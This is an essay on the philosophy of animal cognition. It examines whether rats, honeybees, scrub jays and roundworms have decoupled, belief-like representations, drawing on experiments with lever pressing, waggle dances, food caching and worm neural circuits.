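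Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, looked more closely at the need to taste the reward. They gave rats a sweet solution or a solution of maltodextrin, a carbohydrate. At first, half the rats drank their solution only after 22.5 hours without water, and the other half drank it only when they had free access to water. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the solution while they had free access to water. By the end of training, the groups averaged between 4.2 and 6.2 presses a minute. Before the test, the experimenters deprived half the rats in each group of water.

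This left four groups of seven rats. In the test, when pressing produced nothing, the thirsty rats that had previously drunk the solution while thirsty pressed more than the other three groups. Thirsty rats that had never drunk it while thirsty pressed no more than rats that weren't thirsty. When pressing produced the solution again, both thirsty groups pressed more than the others. So thirst made the solution more rewarding for both thirsty groups, but at first it increased pressing only in the rats that had already drunk the solution while thirsty.

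Hull's general drive cannot easily explain the test result, since both thirsty groups should have had more of it. A second experiment gave each rat two levers, one for sucrose and one for maltodextrin. Each rat had drunk one solution while thirsty and the other while it had free access to water. Given a choice while thirsty, the rats favoured the lever for the solution they had drunk while thirsty. Thirst affected the two levers differently, so it wasn't just making the rats press more.

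Rats also depend on this experience when a need goes away. Bernard Balleine found in 1992 that rats trained to press for food while hungry kept pressing when they were full, unless they had already eaten the food while full. Lopez and Paredes-Olay report this along with Balleine's matching result for rats that became hungry. Rats apparently learn how much a specific food is worth in a given state of need, and then act on that value.

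The same may be true of illness. In some experiments, a single bout of illness after drinking sucrose didn't reduce lever pressing until the rats had tasted the sucrose again. But Rescorla's rats changed their behaviour without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how close an action is to the reward. The rats that needed a second taste pressed the lever and then pushed open a panel to reach the reward, while Rescorla's apparatus had no such panel.

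To test this, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, either pressing a lever and then pulling a chain or the reverse. After one session with sucrose as the reward, they used lithium chloride to make half the rats ill immediately and the other half ill six hours later, too late to produce much aversion. The next day, the rats that had become ill immediately performed the second action less than the other group did, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, all the rats became ill immediately, and then some tasted the sucrose again while others drank only water. The rats that tasted the sucrose performed the first action less than the water group did, but the two groups did not differ on the second action.

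So the rule that rats must taste the food first holds for earlier actions, but apparently not for the last action before the food. Balleine and colleagues think the last action depends more on simple associations between food and the signals that precede it. If so, two steps in the same short routine can depend on a rat's wants in different ways.

### What fine-grained drives would explain

Dickinson thinks the thirsty rats knew that pulling the chain produced the sucrose solution, learned that the solution relieved thirst, and inferred that they should pull the chain. He thinks this inference requires representations that the rat can combine somewhat as people combine sentences.

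Sterelny doubts that rats need anything so sophisticated. He thinks association is enough if rats have fairly specific drives and their learned responses are sensitive to those drives. A rat might, for example, have something like an appetite for sucrose solution as well as hunger and thirst.

In *Human Minds*, Papineau explains how an associative account could work. During training, the solution regularly comes before relief from hunger, so the rat comes to want the solution itself, which psychologists call secondary reinforcement. The rat also becomes disposed to pull the chain whenever it wants the solution. When it later drinks the solution while thirsty, it associates the solution with relief from thirst. Thirst then makes it want the solution, and it pulls the chain because of its earlier training.

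This account also explains why tasting matters, because tasting creates the association between thirst and wanting the solution. Dickinson can explain this too, since tasting gives the rat one of the premises for its inference. The result does not favor either explanation. Papineau is willing to call what the rat does an inference, but one that combines dispositions rather than sentence-like representations.

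In his reply to Sterelny, Papineau accepts that fine-grained drives and association can explain Dickinson's results, but he points out that this is still R-O learning. If a rat's representation of the bell leads to one response when it wants pellets and another when it wants sucrose solution, that representation is decoupled by Papineau's standard. Sterelny has then already granted that rats have decoupled states, and he can't also use the rarity of R-O learning to argue that decoupling came late.

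Sterelny could reject the standard, because two responses in a laboratory is little response breadth and his definition allows decoupling to come in degrees. But he would then need to say how much breadth is enough, which is the question Papineau hoped to avoid.

Papineau's standard may also be too easy to meet. When the bell rings, the activity in the nerve from the rat's ear leads to pressing or pulling depending on what the rat wants, yet few people would call that activity belief-like. Papineau could reply that the nerve's function is only to pass on a signal, not to inform the rat's choice of action. That may be right, but then varied responses under different wants are not enough. The animal must also respond in different ways, not just switch one response on and off, because hunger changes even a roundworm's behavior.

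The rat's sight of the chamber may be decoupled in Papineau's sense, because it can lead to pressing or pulling, but its causal knowledge may not be. Papineau thinks the rat's knowledge that pulling produces the solution probably consists in a disposition to pull when it wants the solution. If so, that knowledge cannot guide any other action. For example, if the rat could get the solution by waiting for another rat to pull the chain, its own disposition to pull would not lead it to wait.

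Sterelny makes a similar point about the rats that distinguished free food from food they had earned. Their sensitivity to causes was sophisticated, but the experiments showed only that they used it to decide whether to press levers. Papineau agrees, and calls this a paradigm of undecoupled information. The lever experiments are therefore good evidence that a rat's learned behaviour depends on specific wants, but much weaker evidence that its causal knowledge is like a human belief.

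### Whether desires evolved like beliefs

Papineau's standard relies on motivational states, but he doesn't think they need to be much like human desires. Sterelny distinguishes drives from preferences. A drive, such as thirst, signals that something inside the body has moved away from its proper level. A preference represents a state of the outside world that the animal aims to bring about, such as a new roof on a house. Sterelny thinks preferences may exist only in humans and their closest relatives, and that even in humans they control only some behaviour.

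Sterelny argues that the pressures that produced belief-like states were largely absent for desire. As Spurrett explains the argument, an animal needs robust tracking because external signals can be complicated or deceptive. But the parts of a single body have the same evolutionary interests, so they gain nothing by deceiving one another. Natural selection should make the body's signals of its needs clearer over time. An animal that feels thirst when it needs water can then act on the feeling, and a built-in ranking of drives can determine which need comes first. Sterelny asks what an animal would gain by acting on preferences about drinks instead.

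Papineau allows that preferences can free an animal from immediate reward, let it acquire new wants, and let it rank its wants against one another. But he doubts that any of these advantages separates preferences sharply from drives. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on the way to food, for example, comes to value passing the landmark, so learning new wants is not unique to primates. Even a basic drive can aim at something outside the body, as the male sex drive aims at impregnating a female and not just at lowering a hormone level.

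Spurrett first replies that the body's signals can be ambiguous even without deception between its parts. Artificial sweeteners activate receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. The response of salt receptors depends partly on how much sodium is already in the body. Even to sense temperature, the animal must combine signals from different kinds of receptor, which are unevenly distributed. Spurrett cites Akins's figures for the human face, where cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on the nose and four to one on the cheeks, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. More receptors could improve accuracy, but building and running them would take energy.

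The sweetener example is weaker than the salt example. A sweetener comes from outside the body, so it shows that taste can mislead an animal about food, not that hunger can mislead it about its needs. In the salt example, the body's own condition changes the signal. Spurrett also points out that an internal condition can involve several organs, which send signals at different speeds and respond to eating or drinking after different delays. The inside of the body can therefore be translucent too, which gives an animal a reason to track its own needs robustly.

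Even with perfectly accurate signals of its needs, an animal would still have to choose what to do. A cold animal could shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A thirsty one could drink, or eat something that contains water. These options differ in how much time and energy they take and how dangerous they are, and being slightly hungry many times is much less serious than being eaten once. Spurrett grants that a fixed ranking of drives will often work well enough. But it will be inefficient when the benefits and drawbacks of the options vary, and other animals may be able to exploit it.

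The rats that had to taste the solution support this reply. They were thirsty, and there is no reason to think their thirst signal was inaccurate. Yet thirst didn't make them press more for a solution that would have relieved it, because they hadn't learned what the solution was worth to a thirsty rat. Sterelny could answer that experience only had to connect one drive to one drink. Even so, the rat had to learn the value of an outcome as well as register a need.

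Spurrett's final objection is that Sterelny has chosen the wrong thing to explain. Sterelny looks for representations of goals and for means-end reasoning, in which an animal works out what actions would bring a goal closer. He finds the clearest cases in games like chess. Spurrett thinks the core of our ordinary concept of desire is the simpler idea that people want some things more than others and, when they have to choose, do what they want more. He therefore thinks an account of desire needs to explain first how an animal comes to value its options by the rewards it gets or expects. Means-end reasoning depends mostly on the ability to represent what an action would lead to, which Spurrett counts as an achievement of representation, not of desire.

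On this view, a rat can have a simple form of desire even if Papineau is right that it learns only by association. Once it has learned what the sucrose solution does for thirst, it wants the solution more when it is thirsty. It wants the solution less after the solution has made it ill. Sterelny would still be right that this falls short of planning, but the same perception can lead an animal to the lever on one occasion and the chain on another without any planning.

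## The honeybee and the scrub jay: putting remembered information to new uses

Papineau reports that Sterelny saw no clear evidence that spatial or causal knowledge supports a broad range of behaviour, though he allowed that both might be decoupled and widespread among animals. Knowledge of places looks like a better candidate for decoupling than a rat's knowledge of levers, because an animal might go to the same place for food one day and shelter the next. But an animal could also have an excellent memory for places and use it only to get from one to another.

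How much this doubt matters depends on what counts as a range. A honeybee uses her memory of a flower patch to fly there, to fly home and to direct other bees to it. These movements are very different, but all are part of collecting food. The bee may have little response breadth if it has to extend across kinds of activity, such as feeding, fighting and building, but a good deal if several uses within one activity are enough. The same problem arises with the western scrub jay, which hides food and returns for it later.

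### One place and four uses

A forager that has found good food performs a waggle dance in the dark hive. She runs straight on the vertical comb while waggling her body, circles back and repeats the run. A run straight up the comb means the food lies in the direction of the sun, and a run 40 degrees to the right of vertical means 40 degrees to the right of the sun. A longer run means a greater distance. The sun's compass direction can change by more than 40 degrees in an hour. According to *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), bees that follow the dance therefore use what they have learned about the sun's path to convert the angle into a compass direction.

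A single vector, the distance and compass direction from the hive to the food, could guide all four of the bee's behaviors related to that place.

| What the bee does | How it depends on f |
|---|---|
| Flies out to the food | She flies f. |
| Flies home | She flies −f, the same distance in the opposite direction. |
| Dances | She turns the angle between f and the sun into an angle from the vertical, and the length of f into the length of the run. |
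| Follows another bee's dance | She works back from the angle and length of the run to f, and then flies it. |

The table doesn't show that one state lies behind all four. A bee could have one memory for flying out and another for dancing, as the frog has separate states for worms and barriers. Edrich (2015), in *Honey bees can perform accurately directed waggle dances*, provides evidence against this. He carried bees from their hive to an unfamiliar place and let them find their own way back. A bee could use what she registered on a single trip home to give precise directions in a dance. She had never flown out to the place, so she could not have been repeating a memory of the outward flight.

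The conversion from flight to dance may still be inborn. *The cognitive side of communication in social insects* describes bees that could dance despite growing up isolated from their colony, although their angles were more disordered. The bee might therefore have one record of a place and a fixed set of uses for it, in which case her response breadth would be limited to those uses.

The list at least extends beyond food. In the 1950s, the zoologist Martin Lindauer discovered that when a colony outgrows its hive, scouts search for a new cavity and dance to indicate the sites they find. They use the same code that foragers use for flowers. Choosing a home would ordinarily count as a different kind of activity from feeding, so Sterelny's doubt seems too strong for the honeybee.

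### Bees released in the wrong place

The vector f from the hive to the food leads a bee to the food only if she starts at the hive. From another position p, also measured from the hive, she needs to fly f − p to reach the food and −p to get home. To work these out, she has to know where she is as well as where the food is. To test whether bees can do this, researchers have caught them and released them somewhere unexpected.

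Menzel, Greggers and colleagues (2005), in *Honey bees navigate according to a map-like spatial memory*, tracked honeybees by harmonic radar, which picks up a small transponder attached to the insect. They caught some bees that knew a feeder from experience and others that had only followed a dance about it, then released them at a different place. The bees first flew straight in the direction they would have taken if nobody had moved them. They then searched slowly, with many turns. Finally they flew fast and straight, either directly to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive. These last flights began all around the hive, at points too far away for a bee to see either the hive or the feeder.

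The bees' first flight resembles a fixed response, since it took them the wrong way. Their final flight looks more flexible, because a bee could head for either of two places from an arbitrary starting point.

Menzel, Kirbach and colleagues (2011), in a later study, *A Common Frame of Reference for Learned and Communicated Vectors*, gave bees information about two places in different ways. The bees had learned to visit one feeder, which was now gone, and then followed dances for another that they had never visited. Both places were the same distance from the hive, on a flat pasture whose horizon varied by less than a bee's eye can resolve. Bees that flew to the place indicated by the dance had followed more rounds of it than bees that returned to their old feeder. When the two places were 60 degrees apart, for example, the first group had followed an average of 23 rounds and the second group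 8.

Some bees reached one place, found nothing and flew directly to the other. The table shows these crossings under the study's strict definition, which required a bee to pass within 50 metres of both places. I calculated the distance between the places from the geometry.

| Distance from the hive | Angle between the places | Distance between the places | Bees that crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 m | 30° | about 336 m | 5 of 23 |
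| 650 m | 60° | 650 m | none |
| 300 m | 30° | about 155 m | 7 of 16 |
| 300 m | 60° | 300 m | 3 of 15 |

None of the bees had flown between the two places before, and each knew one of them only from a dance. To cross, a bee had to combine what she had learned for herself with what another bee had communicated. Menzel and colleagues point out that she could do this by using a map that includes both places or by subtracting one remembered vector from the other. Either method would require the two pieces of information to share a common format, which is harder to explain if each is tied to its own flight.

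### Does a dance tell a bee where the food is?

Wang and colleagues combined the two designs. They trained some bees to a feeder 384 metres from the hive, 60 degrees east of north. They caught other bees that had followed the trained bees' dances but had never found food there, and released these recruits at the hive or at one of five distant sites.

Suppose a recruit is released 600 metres east and 200 metres north of the hive, and the feeder is about 333 metres east and 192 metres north of it. If the dance gives her only a flying instruction, she will fly the distance and direction from the hive to the feeder, but starting from her release site. This will take her to a "virtual feeder" 933 metres east and 392 metres north of the hive, where she should search. But if she has understood the dance as indicating a place, and can work out where she is, she should come back towards the real feeder.

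The displaced recruits first flew roughly in the danced direction, but those that started east of the feeder cut this flight short, as though the landscape was not what they expected. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (Menzel, 2023) presents the more general idea that a bee following a dance recalls what she should see on the way.

The recruits' searches also tended towards the true feeder, although this depended heavily on the release site. Across the five sites, the proportion that came closer to the true feeder than to the virtual one was 17%, 28%, 45%, 69% and 94%. At every site, more than half made at least one run that counted as strongly directed at the true feeder, compared with 82% of recruits released at the hive. None of the displaced recruits landed at the feeder, but only 3 of the 47 released at the hive did, probably because the feeder had no scent.

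The control bees came from a distant hive and didn't know the area. None of those released at one site made a run towards the true feeder, but 38% of those released at another did. So bees can make such runs without any knowledge of the landscape, at least from some starting points.

A simpler explanation is also possible, which is that recruits may have drifted towards the hive as they searched. In the example above, a straight line from the virtual feeder back to the hive passes within about 50 metres of the true feeder, so a recruit drifting homewards would seem to be looking for the food. Wang and colleagues removed the final straight flight home from their analysis, but they compared only the true feeder, the virtual feeder and the release site as goals, not the hive. The control bees that were unfamiliar with the landscape cannot settle this, because they didn't know the way home. The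 experiment is good evidence that recruits use their knowledge of the landscape after following a dance, but weaker evidence that the dance gives them a place on a map.

### Getting home without a map

Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, argue that their model of insect navigation can explain the 2005 flights without a map. The model relies mainly on abilities that insects are known to have. An insect uses path integration to keep a running estimate of the way home, adding up the distances and directions it has travelled. It can also remember the view at a landmark together with the way home from there.

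*Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map* (Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues, 2014) explains the proposal that a lost bee recognises nearby landmarks and averages the homeward vectors she has stored with them. If h₁ and h₂ are the vectors home from two landmarks, she would fly (h₁ + h₂)/2. She would not need to represent where the landmarks are relative to each other.

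A map allows a broad range of responses because an animal can use the same place on it as a starting point, a destination or something to avoid. A memory of the form "from here, home is that way" already specifies the destination. It is closer to one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, and a bee could have hundreds of such memories without having any spatial information it could use for other purposes.

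Cheeseman and colleagues tested the landmark proposal by disrupting the bees' sense of time, which bees need to use the sun as a compass. Six hours of general anaesthesia shifted the bees' internal clocks, so any remembered vector that depended on the sun should have sent them the wrong way. At a site without prominent landmarks, the anaesthetised bees set off in a different direction from the controls. But 19 of 24 eventually reached home, compared with 11 of 13 controls, and the homeward part of their flights did not differ significantly from the controls' in time or distance.

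With so few bees, this result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. When Cheeseman and colleagues compared "no effect" with the possibility that the shift reduced successful returns by up to 20%, the evidence hardly favoured either. In another experiment, where a row of bushes was visible from the release sites, the anaesthetised bees didn't even start in the wrong direction.

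Fred Dyer, a biologist who studies bee navigation, told Scientific American that the results were good evidence against the idea that bees add sun-based vectors, but he was not convinced that they showed a map. He and twelve others also signed a critical letter, *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees* (Cheung, Collett and colleagues, 2014), which argues that the study had tested only one alternative.

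The letter's preferred alternative is view matching. An insect that remembers how the scene looked when it faced home can turn until its current view best matches that memory, then fly forward. View matching requires neither a map nor the sun, so shifting the insect's internal clock would not disrupt it. Cheung and colleagues reconstructed the skyline at the site and blurred it to the resolution of a bee's eye. At two release sites, the best match with a view stored at the feeder pointed roughly towards the hive.

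Those two sites, however, come from the experiment with the bushes. The letter contains no such reconstruction for the flatter site, where the bees started in the wrong direction and then corrected themselves. Cheung and colleagues suggest that anaesthesia may have erased those bees' running estimate of the way home, and that at least 8 of the 24 may have been flying to the feeder they knew. In *Reply to Cheung et al* (2014), Cheeseman and colleagues maintained that a map was still the best interpretation.

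More recently, in *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate path integration. They trained foragers to fly along a patterned tunnel to a feeder 12.4 metres inside. They then caught foragers and new recruits leaving the hive and made them start through a different tunnel, 2 metres long and pointing up to 45 degrees off course. A camera recorded which way the bees turned when they came out. The bees were in view for less than a second on average, so they had little time to use landmarks.

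On average, both groups turned back towards the food, but individual directions varied widely, almost as much among foragers as among recruits. After a 45-degree detour, a bee that resumed her original compass direction would turn 45 degrees, while one that took a shortcut to the food would turn 52 degrees. The results are too scattered to distinguish between such similar angles. A few foragers that went through several different detours seemed to aim for the same place each time, which favours the shortcut, but Hadjitofi and colleagues say that more examples are needed. Longer detours would make the two possibilities easier to distinguish, but bees often refused to fly through tunnels that pointed 60 degrees or more off course.

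So bees can probably adjust a remembered or communicated vector to account for where they have just been. Whether they also have a map is still an open question. Even if the crossings in the 2011 study depended only on vectors, the bees combined information from two sources to make a flight that neither source specified.

### Recombining the parts of a thought

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed that thought requires a stronger form of this ability. According to his generality constraint, a thinker who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G. For example, someone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the bath is full can also think that the kettle is full. Evans took this to follow from what it is to have a thought with parts. If a person could think "the kettle is hot" but nothing else about the kettle, we would have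 no reason to say that one part of the thought concerned the kettle and another concerned heat.

The constraint is relevant to the grain objection, according to which a vervet's states for near and distant eagles might have nothing in common. If the monkey can combine "eagle" with a new distance, or "near" with a new predator, its states probably have parts in common. Recombination is therefore evidence that what appears to be one state with many uses really is one state.

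Bees can recombine some information. A forager can dance for almost any combination of distance and direction, including ones she has never danced before. She can also find nectar, pollen or water in any of those places. But she presumably can't think that the hive is thirsty, or that one flower patch is older than another. Evans's constraint in its full form requires a thinker to be able to apply every property she can think of to every object she can think of.

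In *Invertebrate Concepts Confront the Generality Constraint (and Win)* (2009), Peter Carruthers argues that the full generality constraint is an ideal rather than a condition for having concepts at all. His weaker version requires only that each part of a creature's thought could combine with some other parts. A bee that can represent nectar to the north and water to the east could also represent water to the north, which is enough to meet the weaker version. He had already argued in *On Being Simple-Minded* (2004) that bees have simple beliefs and desires, since a bee uses the same information about a place to guide different actions depending on its current goal.

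The weaker version seems easy to satisfy. A machine with one dial for direction and another for distance has parts that recombine, and nobody thinks it has concepts. Carruthers can fairly reply that the bee's states, unlike the dial positions, combine with her goals to guide action. But that reply depends heavily on the goals. Recombination shows that the bee's information has reusable parts, but it doesn't show that she can use them in many ways.

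One piece of evidence that honeybees check dances against what they know about the area has not held up well. James Gould trained bees to visit a feeder on a boat in a lake and reported that bees in the hive mostly ignored the dances for it, as if they had concluded that there could be no food there. Wray, Klein, Mattila and Seeley tested this again in 2008 and found that bees did not reject dances for such implausible places.

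Elisabeth Camp takes a position between Evans and Carruthers. In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), she argues that a conceptual thinker must be able to entertain many, but not necessarily all, of the thoughts its abilities could combine to produce, and to do so when what they are about isn't present. Both requirements come in degrees. A bee partly meets the second, because she dances in a dark hive to indicate flowers that may be kilometres away. But finding food or following a dance usually prompts her behaviour, and there is little sign that she uses information about a place for purposes of her own.

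Camp has also argued that animals could think with maps instead of sentences. A map's parts recombine freely, because any symbol can go in any position, but a map is a poor way to represent when food will spoil. A thinker with only a map could therefore be very flexible about places but inflexible about everything else. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, likewise hold that decoupling and the ability to combine come in degrees. They read Carruthers as requiring beliefs to be fully decoupled from motivation. A graded view fits the bee better. It also suggests looking for an animal that combines location with a different kind of information.

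### Worms, peanuts and how long ago

Western scrub jays hide thousands of food items and recover them later. Some of the food perishes, so jays would benefit from remembering what they hid and when, as well as where. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested whether they do in *Episodic-Like Memory During Cache Recovery by Scrub Jays* (1998).

The jays hid wax worms and peanuts in trays of sand. They prefer fresh worms to peanuts. On some trials they hid the peanuts first and the worms 120 hours later, and on others they hid them in the reverse order. They could search for both foods four hours after the second hiding, which was either 4 or 124 hours after they had hidden the worms. For one group of jays, worms hidden for 124 hours had decayed and tasted bad. For another group, the experimenters always replaced the old worms with fresh ones.

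Clayton and Dickinson removed all the food before the tests and put in clean sand, so the birds could not find anything by smell. Jays that had previously found decayed worms searched mainly where they had hidden worms if they had hidden them 4 hours earlier, and where they had hidden peanuts if they had hidden the worms 124 hours earlier. Jays that had always found fresh worms searched for worms after both delays. The groups had hidden the same foods at the same times, so an inborn preference for recently hidden worms cannot explain the difference.

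The jays could have done this without thinking about the past. If memories fade in a regular way, a bird could learn that a strong memory of worms leads to a good meal and a faint one to a bad meal. This would still involve what, where and roughly when, but the "when" would be only the strength of the memory. Clayton and Dickinson called the ability "episodic-like" because they had no evidence that the birds relived anything.

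Ingeborg Beling found in 1929 that bees could also learn to come to a feeder at a particular hour. The jays had to register how long ago they had hidden the food rather than the time of day. But both animals could have learned their rule by practice, so the 1998 experiment alone doesn't show that jays are much better than bees at putting remembered information to new uses.

### Learning that a food perishes after hiding it

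*Interacting Cache Memories* (Clayton, Yu and Dickinson, 2003) reports the more revealing experiment. The jays had learned to search for crickets hidden a day earlier but not for those hidden four days earlier, which had spoiled. At delays in between, the birds still generally searched for crickets.

The jays then hid crickets and peanuts in several trays on different days. Before returning to the last tray, they recovered food from earlier ones and found that crickets had already spoiled after an intermediate delay. When they reached the last tray after the same delay, they searched for peanuts instead of crickets.

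The jays hid the food in the last tray before they had any reason to expect the crickets to spoil so soon. They learned this from other crickets in other places. A fixed link between the last tray and digging for crickets would not have changed, because nothing had happened at that tray since they hid the food. The jays seem to have combined their memory of what was where with a new fact about how quickly crickets spoil.

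Finding rotten crickets apparently made the jays value crickets of a certain age less, not crickets in general. In their earlier training, they had often found rotten crickets after four days and still looked for crickets after one. This counts against comparing them to the rats that pressed less for pellets that had made them ill, which would suggest that the jays just came to dislike crickets. Still, a jay could make this change by adjusting how faint a memory has to be before it searches for peanuts instead. It would then have changed one setting and applied it to all its stored memories.

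Even that simpler mechanism would matter here, because it would keep the jay's memories of individual caches separate from the rule for using them. A change in the rule could then affect the use of every memory at once. Sterelny's definition of decoupling requires this kind of separation.

In *Computational Models of Episodic-Like Memory in Food-Caching Birds* (2023), Brea, Clayton and Gerstner built a model that learns by association and reward, and has a store of caching events whose age it can read. The model reproduced the results of 28 experiments with food-caching birds without any capacity for mental time travel, which shows that the birds may not need to relive the past. But it also has hunger variables and a memory that is separate from its rules for hiding and searching, so its success gives no reason to think that the birds' memories are tied to single responses.

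### Moving food that another bird has seen

Scrub jays also steal from one another. In a 2001 study, Nathan Emery and Clayton let jays hide food either alone or while another jay watched, then let them return to it in private about three hours later. The jays moved more of their food to new places if another bird had watched them hide it. Jays that had stolen from others' caches did this, but jays that had only watched others hide food, without stealing any, did not.

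Here the jay uses its memory of where the food is to move the food to a new hiding place rather than eat it. Whether it moves or eats the food depends on information about another bird, which has no bearing on where the food is. The vervet experiments needed this kind of background.

Dally, Emery and Clayton reported in 2006 that jays also keep track of which bird was watching. Each jay hid food in one tray in front of one bird and in another tray in front of a different bird. When one of the watchers was present later, the jay mostly moved the food that bird had seen it hide. A general state of alarm would not explain why the jay chose one tray over the other.

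Elske van der Vaart and colleagues nevertheless proposed a simpler explanation in 2012. In their computer model, a "virtual bird" hides more food when stressed. Another bird's presence causes stress, and so does failing to find food where the virtual bird remembers it. The virtual bird re-hid food in patterns much like those of real jays, although the model represented nothing about what a watcher knew.

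James Thom and Clayton tested the model's main assumption the following year. Their jays again moved more of the food that another bird had watched them hide, but the experimenters found no evidence that stress made jays hide more food. This counts against the stress model, though not against every explanation without mind-reading. A jay might have learned a rule such as "move whatever you hid in front of a rival". Whether the jay thinks about the rival's mind hardly matters for response breadth, because even this rule requires the jay to use its memory of a cache for something other than eating the food in it.

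Results from Eurasian jays, which belong to the same family, are less encouraging. Earlier studies reported that these jays protect their caches by taking account of what a watching bird can see or currently wants to eat. In 2021, Piero Amodio and colleagues, including Clayton, ran five experiments that included replications of this work, and found little evidence of either ability. In a separate paper that year, Amodio and colleagues tested whether the birds hide food where they expect to need it, and found that they spread it across the available places instead.

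These failures concern a different species and more demanding abilities than remembering which food is where, so they don't contradict the experiments with worms and crickets. They are still a reason for caution, because much of the evidence about scrub jays comes from small numbers of birds studied by one research group. An independent replication of the 2003 experiment would be more useful than another experimental design.

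### What the jay adds to the bee

The bee might do better than the jay if the test were how many activities the remembered information serves. She uses information about places to feed, return home, recruit other bees and find a new nest, while the jay's memories, in these experiments, all concern its store of food. But the evidence that the jay's memories are decoupled is stronger in one respect. The bees combined one location with another, or a location with a familiar landscape. To decide about food they had already hidden, the jays used its remembered location together with what they later learned about how that kind of food changes over time.

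The number of activities is therefore a poor guide to breadth. Evolution could give an animal a separate use of the same information for each of ten activities, and the animal might still be unable to add new ones. An animal with only one activity could keep finding new uses for what it knows, because many sorts of facts could affect what it does. The jay shows more of this flexibility than the bee, but still not much, since spoilage and theft are problems that a bird with hidden food can expect to face.

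Bees may not have been given the right test yet. Researchers could teach bees the locations of two feeders with different scents, then let them learn at a third place that sugar water with one of those scents turns bitter after midday. If the bees stopped visiting and dancing for the feeder with that scent in the afternoon, without first tasting bitter water there, they would be using new information to change how they act on a remembered location, as the jays did with the tray of crickets.

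## The roundworm: whether very simple animals pass the test

Bees and jays have a reputation for cleverness, so Sterelny's account isn't undermined if some of their memories turn out to be partly decoupled. The same result in a worm would be harder to reconcile with his account. Christensen (2010), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that decoupled representation, properly understood, is ubiquitous among multicellular animals. He also argues that Sterelny's definition of it doesn't capture belief-like representation.

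Walmsley states the first criticism in terms of timing. On Christensen's view, the most complex control system in Sterelny's account evolved as early as the nervous system did. This claim is slightly weaker than one about all multicellular animals, because sponges are multicellular but have no neurons. On either version, a great many animals that few people think have beliefs would have decoupled states.

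The two criticisms are independent. Someone could accept only the first and conclude that worms have very simple beliefs, or accept only the second and hold that decoupled states are rare but still lack something that beliefs have. Sterelny's definition faces the most serious problem if both are right, because decoupling would then be neither unusual nor a mark of belief.

Christensen thinks some of the framework's key ideas are right, or nearly so, and suggests ways to modify and expand it. One possible direction comes from his earlier research project, *Model-based representation as the basis for the emergence of representationally mediated flexibility* (2008). There he notes that researchers often define cognition as whatever behaviour associative learning can't explain, but don't agree on what kind of processing marks its emergence. As the title suggests, he looks for the answer in model-based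 representation.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is well suited to testing the first criticism. It is about a millimetre long, lives in rotting plant matter and eats bacteria. Biologists have mapped the connections between its 302 neurons. They can also silence a chosen neuron or remove a single receptor, so finding out whether one state underlies several responses is easier than it was with vervets.

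### Crossing a ring of sugar

In *Neural Architecture of Hunger-Dependent Multisensory Decision Making in C. elegans*, Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016) made worms choose between a danger and the smell of food. They drew a ring one centimetre across on an agar plate, using a strong fructose solution that can kill a worm by drying it out. They put two small drops of diacetyl, a food odour that attracts worms, outside the ring. After letting the sugar soak in for five minutes, they put ten worms in the middle and counted how many had left the ring after fifteen minutes. They ran each test at least five times.

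With a 2 molar ring of fructose (about 360 grams per litre), about 30% of the worms left when there was no odour and 80% left when there was. The odour made no difference to worms that lacked the receptor for diacetyl. A 3 molar ring kept nearly all fed worms inside despite the odour. Fifteen minutes without food didn't change this, but after an hour about half the worms crossed, and after five hours even more did. Worms that had gone an hour without food still stayed inside a 3 molar ring when there was no odour beyond it, so hunger had not just made them restless.

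Ghosh and colleagues traced the decision through three pairs of neurons. AWA responds to the odour and ASH to the sugar. Signals from both reach RIM, which the odour inhibits and the sugar excites. RIM then releases the chemical tyramine, which spreads back to ASH and makes it more sensitive to the sugar. This self-reinforcing loop keeps the worm inside, and hunger weakens it by inhibiting RIM.

The table gives the main evidence, all from tests with a 3 molar ring and an odour outside it.

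| Worms | Fed | After an hour without food |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worms | Almost none leave | About half leave |
| Worms without the tyramine receptor TYRA-2 | About half leave | No further increase |
| Worms with RIM silenced | About half leave | No further increase |
| Ordinary worms with tyramine added to the plate | Almost none leave | Almost none leave |

Restoring the missing receptor in ASH was enough to keep fed worms inside again. Adding tyramine had no effect on worms without the receptor.

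Tyramine is not a simple measure of danger, however. *Disexcitation in the ASH/RIM/ADL negative feedback circuit fine-tunes hyperosmotic sensation and avoidance* (2023) reports that worms unable to make tyramine avoided a concentrated glycerol solution more than ordinary worms did, apparently because tyramine also inhibits another sensory neuron. Such worms behaved normally in the ring tests without an odour, but the different solutions and methods may explain the disagreement. *On collective behavior in C. elegans* (2025) reports that wild strains cross a stripe of repellent to reach an attractive odour, while the standard laboratory strain generally doesn't, so the percentages from the ring tests may not hold for worms outside the laboratory.

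### Where hunger has its effect

In the ring experiment, the same barrier stops a fed worm but not a hungry one. This may not meet Papineau's standard of different responses under different wants, because the circuit suggests that fed and hungry worms also register the barrier differently.

Let b be the strength of the barrier and o the attraction of the odour. Hunger might change how the worm uses the same information, by reducing the weight, w, that the barrier has in its decision. The worm would then register b in full but cross when o > wb. Or hunger might change the information itself by making the sensor less sensitive, so that the worm registers only wb and crosses when o is greater than that. The worm crosses when o > wb either way, so an experimenter can't separate the two possibilities by counting the worms outside the ring.

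For worms that have gone an hour without food, the evidence favours the second. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the loop between RIM and ASH accounts for the whole effect of an hour's hunger, and the loop works by changing how ASH responds to the sugar. They recorded from ASH in worms with and without added tyramine, not in fed and hungry worms, so this is partly an inference. Recording from ASH in fed and hungry worms at the same barrier would test it directly.

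In the worm's loop, hunger seems to change what Millikan would call the descriptive side of the state. Beliefs don't usually work this way. For example, badly wanting to go out doesn't make someone think it is raining less.

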